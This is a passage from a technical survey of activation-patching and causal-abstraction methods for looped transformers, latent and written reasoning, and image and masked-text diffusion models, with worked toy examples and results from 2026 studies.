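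In the small models, the patterns accounted for less of the effect of steering. Copying them from steered to unsteered runs raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, while full steering achieved 99.7%, so other parts of the state must also matter.

### Following a path through the loops

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, used a task with a known answer at every step. The model receives the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and must output the node a given number of steps after a starting node. In most of their trained models with at least as many loops as steps, classifiers applied to the hidden state could identify the nodes along the path in order, about one per loop. Models with fewer loops than steps performed several steps per loop.

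They then copied the states at the answer position from a source run into a base run with the same cycle but a different starting node. The main test used six-step questions and a four-layer block that ran eight times. In two of three trained models, patching after loop 2 or any later loop always made the base run give the source run's answer. In the third, this was true only from loop 6 onward.

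So the answer depends on these states, but what they contain is less clear. If they held only the current node, the model should also continue from that node along a different cycle. For example, if the source run has reached node 7 with two steps left, and the base prompt's cycle goes from 7 to 2 to 9, the patched run should answer 9. Sesodia and colleagues ran this test, and the expected answer rose above chance in only one of five models, where it reached 19%. The copied states therefore probably contain something tied to the source run's cycle, such as information about later nodes.

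A similar test worked in Liang, Jin and Pan's *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026). Their models start from an entity and follow a list of relations, such as "employer of". In one model, copying the state at the answer position from a source run into a base run on a different example made the model apply the base run's next relation to the source run's entity. The results may differ because Liang and colleagues' models had learned the links during training, so both runs used the same ones, whereas Sesodia and colleagues' models had to read new links from each prompt.

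The answer can also appear suddenly. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied a 30-million-parameter looped model on 340 questions that required one to ten steps. The correct answer typically took the lead after one loop for the easiest questions and after four for the hardest. On ten-step questions, its median lead over the best wrong answer rose from −0.84 to 6.35 logits in a single loop.

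Some jump is inevitable, since Lam-Muir selected the loop in which the correct answer first took the lead. A fairer comparison is with other loops in which the answer came equally close but did not take the lead, though there were only 71 of these. The jump was larger than the 90th percentile of the changes in those loops in 96% of cases. Lam-Muir did not patch the model or study stopping. Lam-Muir also planned a test that forces an answer just before and just after the jump, but did not run it.

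A jump like this can make a delay look like a loss of information. If a patch postpones the jump from loop 4 to loop 5, and the experimenter holds the exit at loop 4, the correct answer will score about seven logits lower, even though one more loop would restore it. Forcing the model to exit after each loop in turn would show whether the patch removed the answer or only delayed it.

### Do later loops erase a patch?

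A patch at loop 2 affects the answer only if its effect survives the remaining loops. Suppose each loop moves the state halfway towards a value c that the input determines:

h(t) = 0.5 × h(t−1) + 0.5 × c

Suppose each loop halves the difference between the patched and unpatched runs. A patch that raises the state by 8 then leaves a difference of 4 after one more loop and 0.5 after four. Hardly any of the change reaches the output, even though the patched value may have been important when the experimenter changed it.

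Huginn seems to work somewhat like this. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) explains that models of its type start from a random state and receive the input again at every loop, which pushes them towards an end state that depends on the input. A patched state is then much like another random starting point. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) added noise one-tenth the size of the state at an intermediate loop. The noise shrank to 0.892 times its original size in Huginn and grew to between 1.05 and 1.07 times in several versions of another looped model. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) likewise reports that loops that read the input again shrink noise, while loops that only carry the state forward, including Ouro's, amplify it.

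Ouro can amplify noise but still undo a meaningful edit. Wang and Reid edited Ouro and Huginn along directions associated with particular words. In Ouro, each loop tended to rebuild the original content, so an edit worked only if they repeated it in every remaining loop. In Huginn, an edit acted only within about two loops, and editing just before the output worked as well as editing throughout.

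Wang and Reid trace Ouro's behaviour to its training, which requires a usable prediction after every loop. Each loop therefore ends in a state close to the output words, and the next loop has to translate it back. With a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", they detected the concept of Italy in both loop 2 and loop 3. A linear map fitted between the two loops did not carry the concept across, although it preserved a fair amount of the signal's size. So measuring how much of a disturbance remains does not show whether its content was preserved.

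Patches lasted longer in the small models, both in Sesodia and colleagues' results and in Liang and colleagues'. Liang and colleagues patched one position in a model that was following 14 relations, using a source run with the same relations but a different starting entity. Patching the fifth position made the model give the answer for the source run's entity in 73.4% of 64 cases, even though nine relations remained. These patches replaced the whole vector at the position where the model kept its progress, so later loops probably had little left from which to rebuild the original. Liang and colleagues conclude that both types of model they studied have little ability to correct errors. One type receives its input again at every loop, so receiving the input again does not guarantee that a patch will fade.

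A patch at an early loop that does not change the answer is therefore weak evidence that the site is unimportant, especially in Huginn. Several checks can help to explain the null result:

- Read the prediction after every loop, to see whether the patch had an effect that later disappeared.
- Repeat the patch in all remaining loops, in case each loop rebuilds the original content.
- Patch the same site in the last few loops.
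- If the model receives its input again at every loop, patch that input too.

A patch can also fail because its source state comes from the wrong loop. Liang and colleagues found that their model marks each relation as ready or already used. When they replaced a relation's state with its own state from two loops later, the share of correct next steps fell to 9.4%. Adding the average difference between "ready" and "used" states brought it back to 93.8%, while a random change of the same size did not help. A researcher who patches between mismatched loops could therefore copy the right relation and still find that the model does not use it.

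The type of edit also matters. In 97 attempts, Wang and Reid never got Huginn to name a concept they had injected. But when Huginn had computed the content itself, they could redirect that content into different words in 98% of cases. They also found no effect when they removed a single direction from the state, but they did find one when they removed ten.

### Patching latent reasoning steps

Some models reason in a series of extra vectors before they answer, instead of writing out the steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied one such method, CODI, in a small model with six such vectors. Each vector has its own position, so the model can still attend to the earlier ones when it answers. In a looped transformer, by contrast, each loop replaces the previous loop's state.

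The simplest task has three inputs. The model multiplies the first two and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third and adds 1, with all arithmetic modulo 50. For 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16. Liang and Pan changed one input to create a base run with the wrong answer. They then copied activations from the correct run into the base run.

When the second input was wrong, patching the marker just before the first vector could restore the correct answer every time. Patching the first vector restored it in about 80% of cases, and patching the second did so in about 70% at the earlier layers. Patching any later vector never restored it. Yet the intermediate result could be read from all six vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. As with the router scores in mixture-of-experts models, the information was present in places where changing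 it did not affect the answer.

The late patches seem to have failed because they left the wrong value in the early positions, where the model gets the intermediate result, not because later steps erased the patches. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to the vectors and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Letting it attend to just one of the first four vectors restored most of the accuracy.

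When the third input was wrong, patching CODI's six latent vectors never helped, but patching the answer position after the second layer always did. The third input reaches the answer without passing through the latent steps. With four or more steps of arithmetic, Liang and Pan could usually read only the last one or two intermediate results, so the six vectors do not correspond to six steps of a calculation. CODI always uses the same number of vectors, so a patch cannot change when the model stops.

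### Patching written reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning also runs a loop, since each token it writes becomes part of its next input. The loop ends when the model produces an end marker. A patch that changes one token can also change everything written after it and the length of the text.

Suppose a model writes "3 + 4 = 7, and 7 × 2 = 14", and a patch makes it write 8 instead of 7. If the model then continues freely, it may write "8 × 2 = 16", or it may correct the mistake and still end with 14. If the experimenter holds the text fixed, the original 7 stays in the context and the model will probably still answer 14. The model can therefore answer 14 both when the patch changed its reasoning and when the fixed text prevented the patch from doing so.

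*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses two runs of the same prompt, one with a correct answer and one with a false one. It copies the residual stream from one run into the other at one layer and one of the first five generation steps. The model then generates the rest of the text, which can differ from the original. The paper reports the flip rate, the share of runs in which the final answer changes from false to correct or the reverse.

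This measure works for texts of any length, but it does not separate the patch's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text the model writes. The copied activation may have carried information about the right answer, or it may have changed one early word that led the model to a different answer. An experimenter can test this by putting the new word into an unpatched run and letting the model continue. The test is the same as the choice-first comparison in the toy network, with a word in place of an expert. If the answer flips as often as it did with the patch, the word accounts for most of the effect.

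Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, avoid changing the text. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B simple math word problems using two prompts, one containing an example with written reasoning and the other an example with only an answer. Both examples used the phrase "The answer is", which let Dura and colleagues match the point where the model commits to an answer, even though one text was much longer.

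For each token of the written reasoning, they copied one attention head's output into the run without reasoning, always at the position right after the phrase. Copying a single head had little effect. Copying a selected set of heads together moved the predictions towards those of the run with reasoning, while random activations did not. Activations from a different problem also had some effect, so part of what the patches carried was probably general, such as a tendency to produce a certain kind of number.

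This experiment never changes the base run's text, so it shows whether activations from written reasoning can help when the model answers, but not what the model would have answered if one of its reasoning steps had been different. To find that out, the experimenter has to let the model rewrite the text, and should report how often the first changed word appears, how much the length changes, and how often the answer changes.

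Looped models can write out their reasoning too, and Ouro has versions trained to do so. A patch may then change how many loops a token gets, which may change the token and, in turn, how many more tokens the model writes.

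## Diffusion models and the order of denoising

A diffusion model also runs one network many times, but it passes its unfinished output from one run to the next. An image model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. The schedule is usually set in advance, which makes the computation graph fixed. A masked diffusion language model usually chooses which blank to fill next during generation, so a patch can change the order.

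### Image models with a fixed schedule

In FLUX.1[schnell], an open image model, each denoising step sends the noisy image and the prompt through 57 transformer blocks. With four steps, every image takes 228 block runs in the same order. Patching an activation cannot change which blocks run later, so the result is the same whether those choices are recomputed, held or copied. The base and source runs only need to share their random noise.

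As in a looped transformer, a site in this unrolled graph needs a step number. An experimenter can patch it at one step, over a window of steps, or at all of them. Suppose x measures how much a picture looks like a cat, and c is 1 if the prompt asks for a cat and 0 if it doesn't. At each step a layer computes a, which the model adds to the picture:

a(k) = c + x(k)

x(k+1) = x(k) + a(k)

Both runs start at x(0) = 0 and take three steps. With the cat prompt, a is 1, then 2, then 4, and x ends at 7. Without the prompt, a and x stay at 0. The table shows what happens when the experimenter copies a from the cat run into the other run.

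| Steps patched | Final x |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Any one step | 4 |
| Any two steps | 6 |
| All three steps | 7 |

The three single-step effects add up to 12, but patching every step has an effect of only 7, so the single-step effects are not shares of a total. The 4 copied at the last step already includes what the first two steps did in the source run. A patch at the first step copies only a 1, but the base run's later steps build on it. Patching every step shows whether the layer matters, but not at which steps.

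### Comparing prompts on the same noisy image

In this example, the difference in a between the two runs grows from 1 to 2 to 4, although the prompt adds only 1 at each step. The rest comes from differences between the images that built up over earlier steps. To isolate the prompt's contribution at a given step, an experimenter can run both prompts on the same noisy image, which gives a difference of 1 at every step.

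Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, use this comparison to find the training images behind one feature of a generated picture, such as its colour. At each step they compute

response(k) = H(x(k), target prompt) − H(x(k), reference prompt),

where H is a layer's activation, x(k) is the shared noisy image, and the two prompts differ in one factor. They then record how the response changes in size and direction from step to step, and rank training images by how similar their records are.

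To test this, they trained a small model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, and held out red triangles. Of the ten training images ranked highest for shape, 92.0% had the right shape, and of the ten ranked highest for colour, 93.7% had the right colour. TRAK, an earlier method, reached 33.6% for shape, about what random picks would give if the three kinds of image were equally common.

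The responses clearly distinguish shape from colour. But Zhang and colleagues do not patch any activations, so the test does not show that the picture depends on these differences. They also deliberately exclude the prompt's effects at earlier steps by using the same noisy image. The test therefore measures a kind of direct effect for each step, with the picture so far as the mediator.

### Circuits at one denoising step

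In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace how features in FLUX.1[schnell] depend on earlier ones. They train transcoders, wide networks that imitate an MLP using only a few active features at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "cat". To trace a feature at one layer, position and step, they freeze the attention weights and the normalisation's scaling factors. The feature's input then becomes a sum of contributions from earlier features, the model's input and error terms.

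The part of FLUX they studied keeps text and image tokens in separate streams, so they could divide the contributions between the two. They did this for 20 image features at each of the four steps. The text stream's share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. In another model, SD3.5-medium, the share fell less, from 91.5% to 36.1%.

The prompt may still have a large influence on the finished picture. Each graph takes the noisy image at its step as given, so a cat that the text features helped to draw at step 0 counts as image input at step 3. Interventions during generation are more informative about this influence because all later steps can respond. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed a group of text features for "cat" during the first two steps, the cat disappeared from 72.2% of images. When they suppressed the same group during the last two steps, it never disappeared.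 Presumably the cat was already in the picture by then, and the model no longer needed the prompt to keep it.

By default, they change a feature at every denoising step. In one such experiment, they generated 36 pictures from prompts that asked for a dog. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 pictures but produced only one cat. The graph also contained a text feature that seemed to inhibit cat features, and inverting it alone never produced a cat. Combining the two edits turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures, even though each edit was weaker. Testing each edit separately would have missed most of this effect.

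For features in the image stream, the earlier features in a graph accounted for only 46% of the target's value, and error terms accounted for another 30%. Because attention is frozen, a graph also can't show why the model attended to one part of the picture and not another.

An edit at every step also needs a size for each step, because the typical size of activations changes during denoising. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scales its edit to the average activation size at each step. It applies the edit only inside a mask, for example over a dress that should turn red, and keeps the prompt, starting noise and sampling settings the same. It learns its edit directions from models that generate a picture in a single step, where patching one step is the same as patching every step, and then reuses some of them in a multi-step model.

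### Replacing the prompt in selected blocks

An experimenter can also change what selected blocks receive from the prompt. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) pair a prompt such as "the Batman walking through a desert" with a neutral one, "a character walking through a desert". They rank the blocks by how much the tokens for "the Batman" contribute to the image through attention. They then generate the image from the original prompt but give the highest-ranked blocks the neutral prompt. If Batman disappears, the image depended on what those blocks received.

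In PixArt-α, replacing the prompt in four blocks was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested. Removing Picasso's style took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about twelve. In FLUX, knowledge of copyrighted characters was concentrated in fewer blocks than knowledge of animals.

This locates knowledge by depth in the network, not by denoising step. It also shows only that the information in those blocks is necessary for the picture. To test whether it is sufficient, one could give those blocks the original prompt and use the neutral prompt everywhere else.

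In PixArt-α, the replacement is a fixed encoding of the neutral prompt. In FLUX, the text tokens change from block to block as they exchange information with the image, so Zarei and colleagues run the neutral prompt in a second pass and copy its text values into the first. These values depend on the image in the second pass, so anyone repeating the method has to specify whether both passes use the same noisy image or each uses its own.

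### When the sampler sets its own steps

Some samplers for image models set the size of each step from an estimate of their own error. A patch that raises the estimated error can therefore lengthen a run from 11 steps to 14. An experimenter can either let the sampler recompute the step sizes under the patch or replay those of the base run.

Step 9 of one run may also have a different noise level from step 9 of the other, so it makes more sense to pair steps by noise level than by step number. Mazur and colleagues did this when they compared FLUX.1[schnell] with two other models.

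### Which blank comes first

In a masked diffusion language model, the order is usually a choice even when the number of steps is fixed. Asano, Kozuno and colleagues (2026), in *Where-to-Unmask*, write the simplest rule as two operations, repeated until no blanks remain:

1. Give every blank a score and select the position with the highest.
2. Fill that position with the token to which the model gives the highest probability there.

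The score is often the probability of the most likely token, or the difference between that probability and the second highest. All other positions stay blank, and the model predicts them again at the next step.

Suppose a model has to fill in a city, a country and a language for a fictional person from Switzerland. The table shows the model's most likely word for each blank at the first step, along with that word's probability. The patch affects only this step.

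| | City | Country | Language | Filled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | Geneva, 0.6 | Switzerland, 0.5 | German, 0.4 | City |
| Patched run | Geneva, 0.6 | Switzerland, 0.5 | German, 0.7 | Language |

In the base run, the model writes "Geneva" first. Most people in Geneva speak French, so the most likely language becomes "French" at the next step, and the result is Geneva, Switzerland, French. In the patched run, the model writes "German" first. The most likely city for a German speaker is Zurich, so the result is Zurich, Switzerland, German. The patch only made the model more confident about one blank at the first step, without changing the most likely word for any blank, yet two of the three words in the answer changed.

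This is the result with recomputed choices. With held choices, the experimenter forces the model to fill the city first. The most likely city is still Geneva, and the rest follows as in the base run, so the patch has no effect. If the source run filled the language first, then the city, then the country, copied choices also give Zurich, Switzerland, German. Forcing that order without any patch gives the same answer, so the change of order explains the whole effect.

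"Held" can mean fixing only the order or fixing the words as well. If the patch had changed the most likely city from Geneva to Basel, holding only the order would put "Basel" in the text, while holding the words too would keep "Geneva".

In text diffusion models, the standard procedure carries only tokens from one step to the next, and the network recomputes all its activations from the partly filled text. A patch at a single step can affect later steps only by changing which blank the model fills or which word it puts there. If the patch changes neither, or if the experimenter holds both fixed to match the base run, the later steps are identical to those of the base run, assuming no random draws and no stored activations. Image diffusion models are different because the noisy image can carry even a tiny change forward.

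A patch at every step can still have an effect when everything is held, because it changes the probabilities at each step. One way to measure this is the probability of the base run's text under its original order, a calculation that *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) uses to study orders. If the model fills positions i(1), i(2), …, i(n) one at a time, then

log P(text | order) = Σ log p(word at i(k) | words already filled in).

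The experimenter computes this sum with and without the patch and takes the difference. Nguyen's test of Integrated Gradients on Steerling-8B also replayed the original order.

### Tracing a fact in one pass or over several

The simplest way to keep denoising order from affecting an experiment is to read the answer in the same forward pass as the patch. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, do this with LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model. In the source run, they mask only the answer. In the base run, they also mask the subject, such as a person's name. They then copy activations from the source run into the base run and measure how much of the right answer's lost probability this restores.

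Restoring layers 0 to 8 brought back 93.6% of it. Restoring only the attention in layer 0 brought back 23.8%, restoring only the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 brought back 78.1%, and restoring both brought back 94.3%. Further tests suggest that the first layer adds the wording of the question to the subject's position, and that the following MLPs use the combination to look up the fact. No choice occurs between the patch and the measurement, so the three definitions agree.

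*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) also reads the answer in a single pass, at the first blank. It compares LLaDA and Dream, another masked diffusion model, with ordinary language models of similar size. In all of them, the early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject helped recall the fact.

Changing facts at this location worked well for one-token answers but much less well for longer ones. Suppose the edit should change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami". Park and Jo first fitted the edit with both words blank. During generation, however, the model may fill in one word first and then predict the other from half-filled text, a state for which the edit was never fitted. Performance largely recovered once they included such states in the fitting. A result from a single pass may therefore not hold for the states in a complete run.

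In *TimeROME-DLM*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) trace facts over a whole run of eight steps. They add noise to the subject at every step and restore the clean activation at one layer and one step. The sampler then continues freely, so this is a patch with recomputed choices. They measure how much the restoration raises the log-probability of the right answer at later steps.

The effect was largest in layers 8 to 19 at the second and third steps, though this is an average over only eight facts. Yao and colleagues conclude that the early MLP site known from ordinary language models disappears in masked diffusion models. This seems to contradict Park and Jo, but the two experiments measure different things. Park and Jo read the answer before the model fills in any tokens, whereas an effect at a later step has to pass through the tokens the model fills in.

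The formula in *TimeROME-DLM* scores both the patched and unpatched runs on the unpatched run's text. Taken literally, it would give zero at every step after the patch, because a patch applied at one step can affect later steps only by changing tokens. The procedure the paper describes in words, in which the patched run fills in its own tokens, is the one that makes sense.

They then use the location they found to make the model forget facts. Applying their edit at every step lowered the log-probability of those facts by 83 nats (units of the natural logarithm), compared with 32 when they applied it at only one step. Their explanation is that an edit at one step affects only the tokens the model fills in at that step.

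The method was also applied to LLaDA-MoE, which combines masked diffusion with mixture-of-experts layers. In such a model, a patch can change both which experts run within each pass and the order of denoising across passes. An experimenter could hold either one fixed while recomputing the other.

### Comparing circuits with the order held

Developers can turn an autoregressive language model into a masked diffusion model by training it further. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, examined how this training changes which connections matter for a task. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, which started from Qwen's weights, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. For each model and task, they used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection and kept the 1,000 with the largest effects.

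For the diffusion models, the clean and corrupted inputs had the same blanks, schedule and denoising steps, and differed only in their visible words. A difference between the runs therefore can't have the trivial explanation that one has more blanks, and so less information, or is at an earlier step. But this design also rules out any effect through the denoising order, because both runs have filled the same blanks at every step. The experiment therefore uses held choices, which here are the same as copied choices. This suits the gradient method, which cannot detect the jump when a different blank is filled first.

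The table gives the results for Qwen and Dream. The number of shared connections follows from the overlap that Kong and colleagues report. Average depth is the average layer, weighted by the size of the estimated effects.

| Task | Shared connections, out of 1,000 | Average depth, Qwen | Average depth, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify which person received something | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Complete a year later than a given one | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
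| Reach a target number by arithmetic (Countdown) | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Fill a gap in the middle of a text | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |

In the last two tasks, the words depend on what comes before and after them, and the important connections moved to much earlier layers. This shift also happened in DiffuLLaMA. The overlap is less consistent, since the gap-filling task shares more connections than the first task in Dream but far fewer in DiffuLLaMA. For the first task, removing the shared connections lowered accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other connections at random left it at 92.4%.

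The order in which the model writes an answer probably matters most in a task like Countdown, where every number has to fit the target. The Countdown circuit describes how Dream fills given blanks, but not what determines the order in which it fills them.

A further limitation is that Kong and colleagues used only problems that both models solved. Dream solved 47.7% of the Countdown problems, but only 20.3% were solved by both models. The selection therefore excluded more than half of Dream's successes, including any that depended on an order an ordinary language model cannot use.

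### Steering at every step or at selected steps

Steering studies usually leave the sampler free, so they use recomputed choices. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find directions in a model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, then add one of these directions at each of 30 denoising steps. They add it at every position in Dream, but only at positions that are still blank in LLaDA.

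Their score weights the increase in the concept more heavily than fluency. At the deepest layer tested, the best score was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen. At a middle layer, Qwen scored slightly higher, at 0.14 to Dream's 0.11. Wang and colleagues conclude that steering often works better in diffusion models. The comparison does not show why, because Dream's edit acts on the same position up to 30 times and can also change the order of denoising.

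Editing only the blanks also makes the set of edited sites depend on the order in which the blanks are filled. If the edit makes the model less confident about a word, that position stays blank for longer and receives the edit more often.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) vary the timing of the intervention. They recorded when features for topic, sentiment and style become active in four diffusion language models. In MDLM, a small model that takes 1,024 steps, half of the growth in topic features occurred in the first 2% of the run, while sentiment features took 23% of the run to reach the same point. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter of the run.

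They then compared three schedules: the same strength at every step, the same strength within a limited interval, and an adaptive one. The adaptive schedule divides the run into blocks and gives each a weight:

weight of a block = its share of the growth / the largest share.

If four blocks account for 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the growth, their weights are 1, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.08.

| MDLM, average for one attribute | Confidence that the text has the attribute | Perplexity |
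|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2% | 46.0 |
| Same strength at every step | 89.5% | 86.3 |
| Limited interval | 89.6% | 88.5 |
| Adaptive | 89.1% | 59.7 |

Here the adaptive schedule had almost the same effect on the attribute and damaged the text much less. In LLaDA the text was also better, but confidence fell from 95.0% to 84.8%.

At the same strength setting, the adaptive schedule produced text at least as good as constant steering in 97.5% of comparisons. This is expected, because its weights never exceed 1 and so it edits less overall. Comparisons where the two schedules had the same effect on the attribute are more informative, and in 82.2% of these, across all four models, the adaptive schedule produced better text. But when Zhou and colleagues matched text quality instead, the adaptive schedule had the stronger effect in only 46.7% of comparisons. The apparent size of its advantage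 therefore depends on whether effect or text quality is matched.

Neither study shows how much of the steering effect comes from changes in the denoising order. An experimenter could test this by repeating the steered run in the same order as the unsteered run, while still letting the words change.

### Changing only the order

Some studies change the order directly. Asano and colleagues trained LLaDA and Dream on several tasks and then varied only the score used to choose which blank to fill next. The table shows LLaDA's accuracy.

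| How the next blank is selected | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20.0% | 0% |
| Left to right | 50.5% | 0% |
| Largest lead over the second most likely token | 60.5% | 11.0% |
| Largest lead of the correct token | 84.5% | 99.5% |

The last rule needs the correct answer, so a model could not use it in practice. It delays filling every blank where the model would currently make a mistake, which gives the model some information about the answer. The result shows how much the order can matter, but the gap is not a fair measure of how badly the usual rules choose.

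Asano and colleagues also used the last rule for nine-tenths of a run and a worse rule for the remaining tenth. On most tasks, accuracy fell furthest when the worse rule came early. A patch that changes the order early is therefore likely to have a larger effect than one that changes it near the end.

Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, use the order to steer. At each step, they complete the text provisionally with the model's most likely words. They then remove each provisional word in turn and measure how much the text's score for a target, such as a particular sentiment, falls. The next position to fill is the one with the highest value of

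λ × confidence + (1 − λ) × contribution to the target.

With λ = 1, this is the usual rule. The model fills one blank per step for 60 steps, always with its most likely word at that position, so only the order changes.

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raised the average sentiment score from 0.35 to 0.63 in LLaDA and from 0.30 to 0.71 in Dream. For dialogue summaries, the estimated probability that the dialogue supports the summary rose from 0.31 to 0.54 in LLaDA. The text became somewhat less fluent. A random order changed the target scores much less and harmed fluency more, so the improvement did not come just from changing the usual order. The results also held when a different classifier scored the finished texts.

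None of the three definitions fits this experiment, because it patches no site and takes its order from neither a base nor a source run. It is closest to the choice-first comparison in the toy network, which changes the choice and leaves the content alone. Aigueperse and colleagues also combined the new rule with ordinary activation steering, which makes it possible to compare the two. These are Dream's sentiment scores:

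| | Usual rule (λ = 1) | Target-aware rule (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No activation steering | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Activation steering | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Steering alone adds 0.14, the new rule alone adds 0.41, and together they add 0.50. The interaction is −0.05, so the two effects are nearly additive. But each column fixes the rule, not the order. Steering changes the model's confidence, so the same rule can produce a different order in each row. The 0.14 may therefore include some effect of reordering, and removing it would require replaying the exact order from the unsteered run while steering.

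Their second method selects positions by confidence as usual, but fills one, two or three blanks at each step, depending on the model's confidence and on how well the provisional text meets the target. A text of 60 tokens can then take from 20 to 60 steps. If a patch raises the model's confidence, the run may end earlier, as in a looped transformer with an exit rule. To hold the choices fixed in such a model, an experimenter has to replay both how many blanks the base run filled at each step and which ones.

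## What a high-level causal explanation must say about the path

Patching experiments measure effects, but researchers usually want to know which algorithm a network carries out. Causal abstraction lets them test this. They propose a small causal model, called the high-level model, and check whether interventions on it and on the network have matching results. If the network's path can change, they must also decide whether the high-level model should include the path.

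### Matching a network to a simpler model

Geiger and colleagues define the match through an alignment. The alignment gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, such as four neurons. The groups do not overlap, and the explanation ignores any variables left over. A map, τ, translates the values in each group into a value of the high-level variable. The high-level model H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every intervention i on L that has a counterpart ω(i) on H,

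τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i).

One example is a task with four shapes, where the answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The high-level model has one variable for each comparison and an output that checks whether the two comparisons agree. For the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the answer is "false". In a source run on square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair does not match. Copying the first comparison from the source run into the base run makes both comparisons false, so the high-level model's answer becomes "true". Copying the values of the corresponding neurons must also change the network's answer to "true".

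Trained networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = patches for which both models give the same output / all patches tested.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average over patches drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. If every input serves as its own source, the patches change nothing, and IIA only measures how often the network and the high-level model agree on ordinary inputs.

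IIA also needs a baseline. If a researcher draws the shapes at random from three kinds, the first comparison has the same value in the base and source runs five times in nine. In a network that solves the task, a site with no effect would therefore score 56%.

### Three positions on the path

One position is that the path is an implementation detail, so the explanation should survive any change of path. Another is that the path is part of the algorithm and needs its own high-level variable. One can also hold that each path has a separate explanation. Three small networks, each with experts A and B, illustrate these positions:

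- **Implementation detail.** Odd numbers go to A and even numbers to B, but both experts double the number. The high-level model is just "output = 2 × number".
- **Part of the algorithm.** Prompts with the word "double" go to A, which doubles the number, and prompts with "square" go to B, which squares it. The high-level model needs one variable for the number and another for the operation.
- **Separate explanations.** The network adds three numbers. If the prompt uses plus signs, the site holds the sum of the first two numbers and A adds the third. If it uses commas, the site holds the sum of the last two and B adds the first.

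In the first two networks, the site holds the number. The table shows what happens when an experimenter copies the site, the choice of expert, or both.

| | Both experts double | Experts double or square | Site holds different sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (uses A) | 5 | double 5 | 1 + 2 + 3 |
| Source input (uses B) | 8 | square 8 | 4, 5, 7 |
| Base output | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Site copied, choice held | 16 | 16 | 15 |
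| Choice copied, site unchanged | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| Site and choice both copied | 16 | 64 | 13 |

Copying the choice alone should never change the output if the path is an implementation detail, but if the path is part of the algorithm, the output should change as the high-level model predicts, here from 10 to 25.

If each path has its own explanation, patches should work within a path but may fail between paths. Copying the site from "4 + 5 + 7" into "1 + 2 + 3" gives 9 + 3 = 12, as the explanation for plus signs predicts. Copying it from "4, 5, 7" instead gives 5 + 7 + 3 = 15, which omits the 4 and includes the third number from both prompts.

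But we can combine the two explanations into one model with a variable for the path, which makes it a small gated graph. That model predicts the 15, the 4 and the 13, so this network also fits the view that the path is part of the algorithm. We need separate explanations only if the combined model fails on patches between paths, for example because expert A gives erratic outputs for values that normally go to B. Separate explanations are also harder to refute, because they make no prediction about those patches.

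An explanation that leaves out the path can also contain a variable with no consistent effect. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, recounts a standard example in which raising total cholesterol appeared both to increase and to decrease the risk of heart disease, because total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently. Similarly, in the toy network from earlier sections, raising h increases the output through expert A and lowers it through expert B. A model that includes h but not the expert cannot predict what happens when an experimenter forces the choice of expert.

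Whether a high-level explanation must include the path may depend on the token. Yoon and colleagues found that most tokens in one model's last layer remained easy to predict when other experts were selected, which fits the view that the path is an implementation detail. But when Athmaram and colleagues forced a colon in a type annotation onto the path for clock times, the model wrote digits, so the path mattered there. It also depends on how coarse the high-level output is. Rerouting that moves a logit slightly matters to an explanation of the exact logits, but it will rarely change which answer the model gives.

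### A variable for the choice can still fail

Adding a variable for the choice does not guarantee a match. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers by calculating

½ (|x1 − x2| + x1 + x2).

A simpler model of the network has one yes-or-no variable, which records whether x1 is at least as large as x2. The model returns x1 if it is and x2 if it is not. This model is presented as an abstraction of the network, and the two agree on every ordinary input.

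An interchange intervention distinguishes the network from the simpler model. Let the base input be (1, 3) and the source input (7, 2). Copying the "yes" from the source run makes the simpler model return 1. Copying the values of the corresponding neurons, which hold the difference of 5, makes the network return ½ (5 + 1 + 3) = 4.5. The outputs differ because the neurons carry the size of the difference, which the yes-or-no variable leaves out.

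A variable that names only the selected experts could fail in the same way, because it leaves out their weights.

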